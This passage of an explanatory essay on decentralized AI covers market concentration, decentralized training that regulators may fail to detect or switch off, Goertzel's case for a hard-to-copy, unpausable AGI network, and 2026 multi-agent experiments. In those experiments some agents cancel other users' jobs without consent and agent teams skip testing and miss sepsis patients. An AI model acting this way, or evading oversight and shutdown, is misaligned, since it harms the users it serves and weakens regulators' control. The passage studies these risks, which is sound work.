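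Fetch.ai has advertised 2.7 to 3 million agents, but an audit in early 2026 found only about 36,000 active on its network, little more than 1% of that number, as Hayes reports. The advertised figure seems to include agents that were only registered. The audit, Dey and Viradecha's *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026), also tested the platform's roughly 204 documented functions and found that some did not work. They call the platform an "early-stage agent cloud" and note that it was changing quickly.

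SingularityNET does not seem to have published comparable figures for its own marketplace. Blockchain records would not replace them, because its payment channels can bundle many purchases into one transaction. The most useful figures would be how many people bought a service in a given month, how much they spent, and how many came back, and SingularityNET is in the best position to provide them. Without them, there is no good evidence that the marketplace has grown beyond the modest usage that Mafrur described in 2025.

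### Who controls the strongest AI in 2026

The problem that Montes and Goertzel identified persists. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Investors have reinforced this concentration. S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) reported in February that capital was consolidating around the developers of leading models, along with some new infrastructure companies. Ropes & Gray's *Artificial Intelligence Q1 2026 Global Report* (2026) also found money flowing into fewer, larger deals.

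Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Counterweights and Complementarities*, trace this concentration to the huge amounts of data and computing power that large models need. They cite a reported cost of more than $100 million to train OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4. They see blockchain as a possible counterweight, but warn that using one "does not guarantee decentralization", which depends on how people design and govern the system. They also list the effect of decentralized marketplaces on concentrated power as a question for future research. That question remains open seven years after Montes and Goertzel proposed such a marketplace as the solution.

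Open-weight models have done more to loosen the large companies' hold. Their developers publish the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. The best ones are Chinese and are some months behind the leading models. In July 2026 the Chinese startup Moonshot released Kimi K3, which it describes as the world's largest open-weight model (Ishtiaque, 2026, *AI Race Heats Up*). An independent developer can build on a model like this without joining a marketplace or buying a token, but has no say in how Moonshot trains its next model or whether the company releases it. In the terms of the 2019 paper's title, open weights help distribute AI and widen access to it, but do much less to democratize decisions about it.

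Anthropic is an example of how concentrated those decisions can be. It is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a public purpose against profit. A small body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of its board.

This differs somewhat from the arrangement that Montes and Goertzel criticized, because the trustees who choose most of the directors have no direct stake in the profits. It may well lead to better decisions than shareholders would make, but it leaves control with a very small group, and the public has no vote. SingularityNET's token holders did have a vote, although the Foundation could veto anything they approved.

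## Whether decentralized AI is safer, and what Montes says now

The main safety objection to decentralized AI is that nobody may be able to find it or switch it off if something goes wrong. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) sets out this objection for the training of large models, when a model gets most of its abilities.

Developers train a large model by running many copies of it at once on different parts of the data. They have to combine the results from all the copies, which has required very fast connections between chips, so companies have put their chips together in huge data centers. The largest training runs use well over 100 megawatts, about as much power as 80,000 households. A government can find a site like that and hold its owner responsible.

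Newer training methods cut communication between copies of a model by a factor of up to 500. Two startups, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, have used such methods to train models with about 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) over ordinary internet connections between continents. In one run, the copies synchronized only once every 38 minutes.

### What regulators could lose

Kryś and colleagues expect three problems. More people would own powerful models, including people who would misuse them. Governments would find training harder to detect, because a developer could split a large run into pieces too small to be regulated. In a fully decentralized network, computers could join or drop out without stopping the training, so there would be no obvious place to intervene. Publishing a model's weights doesn't have quite the same effect, because running a large model for many users still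 takes expensive hardware, most of which is in data centers.

The danger depends on how good these models become. Kryś and colleagues note that the models performed worse than ordinary ones of similar size, and that no training system was yet fully decentralized in 2025. They expect large companies to stay ahead, partly because those companies can adopt any method that the decentralized projects invent. Kryś and colleagues think governments may not need to intervene if decentralized models stay well behind and defenses against misuse improve.

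Kryś and colleagues also see benefits in decentralizing AI. Cheap models under collective ownership could protect people and countries from losing economic and political power to a few AI providers. Decentralized training could draw on private data, such as car sensor readings, without the owners handing it over. They take no position on whether decentralizing AI is good overall.

Their objection applies only weakly to SingularityNET today, because many of its sellers could be using rented cloud servers and a regulator can contact its Foundation. The objection applies much more strongly to the AGI network Goertzel wants to build, which would have no central owner.

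### One agent for everyone, or one each

Montes and Goertzel expected AIs to become more capable and beneficial by coordinating in an open market. Two 2026 experiments tested how well groups of AI agents coordinate, though neither took place in a market.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared one agent serving several users with a separate agent for each user, when the users had competing claims on something scarce. They used five models and 77 scenarios across four settings. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for everyone's jobs. In another, programmers had to get their fixes into a shared project before a deadline. In a third, a fully booked clinic could fit in an urgent patient only by moving someone else's appointment.

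The table gives results for two Anthropic models when the separate agents could send each other messages. The clinic figures are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without the displaced patient losing out. The other figures are percentages of the best possible result.

| Setting | Model | One agent for everyone | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
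| Computing budget | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Software deadline | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Software deadline | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Claude Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| Clinic | Claude Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and bookings, a single agent honored a particular user's request about twice as often as a team did.

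Many agents in the computing test did nothing. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. Agents built on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models instead canceled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Those runs usually scored higher overall, but the researchers whose jobs were canceled were still worse off.

Better organization fixed much of this. When Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent and told it to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight users did better than the single agent. For the software deadline, Opus 5 teams did about as well without a lead if every agent knew the order of priority. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. So separate agents can work well together, but they need shared rules, which they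 didn't come up with on their own.

### Why teams of agents checked less

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied agents with a common goal. In their main test, nine agents running on the same model, a project manager and eight programmers, built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one $500.

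The agents could not meet both the safety goal and the savings goal. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of those while discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the test, teams of agents caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than single agents did. For two less capable models, the gaps were 1 and 5 points. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An operator can't predict how a team of agents will behave from testing a single agent.

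On the sepsis task, team members tended to stick to their own modules. They were less likely than a single agent to run the finished program on real data, notice that it was missing patients, or fix it when they did. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. The difference fell to about 4 points once Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for whether the agents tested the program, found the problem and fixed it. This is good evidence that diffusion of responsibility, where each member leaves a problem to the others, caused much of the gap. The evidence was weaker for the news task.

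Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with the power to change any file, raised the average sepsis score by 26 points. When the manager also wrote a safety specification, the gain was 32 points.

### How much this applies to an open market

Unlike both experiments, a market has prices. The agents sharing a computing budget often failed to put valuable jobs first. In a market, a researcher with an urgent job could outbid the others, and nobody would need to rank the jobs. This would help when people's budgets matched their needs, but a student with an important deadline might still be outbid by a rich laboratory with a trivial one.

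The sepsis test is closer to what happens when one SingularityNET service hires others. In the Japanese lectures example, the transcriber and the translator could each do the agreed work while nobody checked the final summary. The service that took the order could act as the safety lead, but it couldn't rewrite another seller's program. It could only report the problem, stop paying, or hire another service.

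These experiments also don't compare centralized AI with decentralized AI. All nine agents in the sepsis test worked for one operator, as a large company's agents would. The results are evidence against the hope that cooperating programs will be beneficial by default, but they also apply to a large company's teams of agents.

### Goertzel's seven conditions

Goertzel now agrees that decentralized AI is not automatically safe. In a 2026 blog post, *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, he argues that which route is safer depends on seven conditions. He also argues that his Hyperon software would do well on these conditions if it ran on ASI:Chain, the ASI Alliance's planned blockchain.

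| Condition | The question | Goertzel's case for Hyperon |
|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Does AGI need giant data centers? | It can run on ordinary machines |
| Observability | Can people see what it is doing? | People can read its reasoning steps |
| Takeoff | How suddenly will it improve itself? | Unknown, but its changes would be easier to follow |
| Forkability | Can someone copy it and run it alone? | A copy would lose the benefits of the network |
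| Lead-scaling | Will the network stay ahead of copies? | It improves faster as more people join |
| Offense and defense | Does AI help attackers or defenders more? | Many participants can find and fix weaknesses |
| Stewardship | Are those in charge well-meaning and competent? | Participants share control, within set limits |

He accepts the core of the objection from Kryś and colleagues, that governments would have no large sites to monitor. He uses the same point against Anthropic's proposal to preserve the option of pausing AI development. If AGI can run on scattered ordinary computers, he argues, nobody could enforce a pause, so the only choice left is which kind of decentralized system to have.

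This argument is partly circular. The large sites would lose their importance because someone had built an AGI that didn't need them, and Goertzel is trying to build one. He could answer that someone else will do so anyway, and he does argue that AI capabilities reach everyone within months. But by his own account Hyperon does not yet outperform the large companies' models, and those companies still depend on very large data centers, which governments can regulate for now.

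His argument about observability is stronger. Hyperon combines neural networks with explicit logic, and people can inspect a chain of logical steps more easily than the billions of numbers in a neural network. But that advantage comes from Hyperon's design rather than from decentralization. The SingularityNET marketplace accepts services of any design, and Mafrur found that buyers can't verify which model a seller ran.

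Goertzel acknowledges that a small group might need only a brief advantage in biology to release a deadly virus, while its opponents would have to be ready for every kind of attack. He also acknowledges that a government might rebuild enough of the network on its own to do without the rest, and that large token holders could take over the voting, a problem he calls unsolved.

### Making the network hard to copy

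A good network would offer little protection if anyone could copy it and remove the safeguards. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, Goertzel proposes to prevent this by spreading a crucial part of the system, inference control, across many computers. Inference control chooses the next step of reasoning from a huge number of possibilities, and he considers it the hardest part of logic-based AI.

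The proposal relies on secret sharing. Suppose the secret is the number 12, and three computers hold the randomly chosen pieces 31, −4 and −15, which add up to 12. Someone who sees only two of the pieces can't work out the total. A related technique, secure multiparty computation, lets the computers calculate with their pieces without putting them together. Hyperon's network would use it to reveal only the next reasoning step, so that no machine held the whole controller. Because encryption is slow, most of the reasoning would run without it.

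Goertzel argues that this protection need not make the system much less capable. If several methods of reasoning come within a small amount ε of the best possible performance, designers can pick the one hardest to copy and lose at most ε. The logic is sound, but it assumes that at least one of those methods is hard to copy. He has a draft of the mathematics but no working system.

Goertzel presents the scheme as a defense against copying, but it might also partly ease the worry about switching AI off. If the controller needed 60 of 100 computers to work, any 41 operators could stop it by refusing to take part, though a regulator would have to find and persuade that many.

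Goertzel lists several ways the scheme could fail. An attacker could watch the network's behavior long enough to train an imitation, or create many false identities to get a majority. The group with legitimate control could ask for something harmful. The network would also be easiest to copy early on, before it had built up much shared experience. He says decentralization doesn't "fully solve anything" by itself.

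### Public ownership and slowing down

Two other proposals in 2026 would address the power of large AI companies without decentralizing the technology. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Fortune, 2026). A public fund would hold the shares and give Americans voting rights, board seats and, eventually, payments. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders wrote that the issue is who will own and control the future.

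The Sanders plan would help democratize AI, in the terms of the 2019 paper's title, but leave it centralized. Goertzel's general argument counts against the plan. He writes in the first of his two posts on catastrophe that a state's ultimate goal is its own dominance, and he wants governments to participate in a wider network instead of being sole owners. But the plan has one clear advantage over token voting, since citizens would not have to buy a vote. People outside the United States would have no say under the plan, while Goertzel's network could admit them.

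The other proposal came in September from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who called on the leading laboratories to improve their models more slowly. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, grants that the risks are real and that developers are not being careful enough. But he thinks sincere worry has become mixed with self-interest and elitism. In his view, evil happens to people, companies and nations when competition pushes them out of balance, so it is a mistake to look for the right people or institutions to entrust with AGI.

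That is a fair warning against trusting any one company. It is much less useful for judging whether slowing down would be wise, because self-interested people can still give good advice. The warning also applies to Goertzel's own project, since he says that groups of humans and AIs can go bad too.

Some people outside SingularityNET share his broader view. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), technologist and investor Ramez Naam calls concentrated power the greatest risk and wants AI capabilities to be widely available. He argues for many competing AIs, which doesn't require a blockchain.

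### Cognitive integrity

Montes (2026) takes a different approach in *The First Infrastructure of Intelligence*, a four-page preprint posted in April. He argues that aligning an AI model is not enough if the people overseeing it can no longer judge it properly. He says they need cognitive integrity, which he defines as the capacity of a "bounded system", such as a person, a laboratory team or an institution, to maintain "calibrated attention, trust, contestability, and decision under pressure".

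Suppose a hospital uses an AI to summarize patients' records. Its doctors have calibrated trust if they rely on the summaries about as much as their accuracy warrants. They have contestability if they can challenge a summary and trace how the AI reached it. If they can do neither, the AI has taken over part of their judgment, even if most of the summaries are right.

Montes accepts that people will hand some of their thinking to machines, as they already do with notebooks and instruments. He worries most about "failed reintegration", in which a person or institution changes and then cannot become coherent again. At the hospital, automatic rules might keep deciding who gets a bed after everyone has forgotten why the rules exist. He calls such leftovers "cognitive debris".

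To prevent this, he recommends "cognitive rails", which include records of where information came from, verified identities, audits and protected ways to dissent. These safeguards are sensible, and many are familiar from other institutions. His contribution is the idea that AI safety assessments should measure human judgment. He lists things to look for, such as whether people can still reconstruct the reasons for a decision, but gives no scale or experiment for measuring them.

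### Escape cost

The second preprint, *Path-Sensitive AGI Alignment* (May 2026), applies this idea to the course of AI development. It argues that tests of an AI's present behavior miss how it came to behave that way and how hard it would be to change direction. Two systems could behave equally well today, yet one could be much harder to understand, correct or do without.

The preprint therefore describes AI development as a path through a space of possible states. Each state includes the model, its surroundings, its records, the institutions that depend on it, the available means of governing it and people's ability to evaluate it. Each path has an "escape cost". The abstract does not define the term, but it seems to mean how hard the path would be to leave.

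Two hospitals could use the same AI with the same error rate, but if one still has staff who can do the work themselves and the other let them go years ago, the second would find it far harder to stop using the system. Testing the AI wouldn't reveal this difference. A government might have similar trouble with an AI network that it couldn't switch off, and so might a business that had built everything around one company's model. Both decentralized and centralized AI can therefore be hard to stop using.

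*Path-Sensitive AGI Alignment* offers definitions and a mathematical framework, but acknowledges that it has no model fitted to real AI systems. Its main point is still useful because a safety test of current behavior alone would miss the difference between the two hospitals.

### Federated and centralized arrangements

The April preprint briefly returns to whether decentralized AI is safer, a question the 2019 paper seemed to have settled. Montes writes that federated arrangements can keep failures from happening all at once and make it harder to take over everything through a single point, but can fragment judgment if the shared rails are thin. Centralized arrangements can keep decisions coherent and fast, but can concentrate errors and produce a brittle consensus. For him, the important variable is "less the architecture label than whether the arrangement preserves" contact with reality,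 records of origin, the ability to act within limits, and the capacity to form a healthy whole again after a change.

He does not define "federated", which usually describes separate bodies that govern themselves but cooperate under common rules. If ten hospitals each chose a different diagnostic AI, a flaw in one product would harm patients at only one hospital. But if the hospitals' records were incompatible, doctors might struggle to compare results and notice the flaw. A single shared system would be easier to correct, but a flaw in it would affect all ten hospitals until someone fixed it.

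Recent experiments support him on both points. Separate agents in the software test did much better once they shared an order of priority, which is a simple kind of rail. Separate agents can also fail together. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents built on OpenAI's GPT choose between two roads. After a one-sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. A marketplace whose sellers all relied on the same few models could fail in the same way.

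Montes now treats decentralization as one option with its own dangers, which is more cautious than the 2019 paper but not a retraction of it. In the April preprint, he doesn't mention the 2019 paper and cites two of Goertzel's 2025 papers in support of his argument. Someone could consistently believe that a decentralized market is the best arrangement and that it needs strong rails to work.

Their joint book, *The Consciousness Explosion*, came out in 2024, between the two positions. Goertzel cites it as a longer treatment of the issues in his posts on catastrophe and doesn't suggest that it took a different view of decentralization. But his description of the book doesn't establish what Montes thought at the time.

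A blockchain could supply some of the rails that Montes wants, but SingularityNET uses one mainly for payments. If a summary of a Japanese lecture turned out to be wrong, the blockchain could show that the translator was paid, but not what the translator produced.
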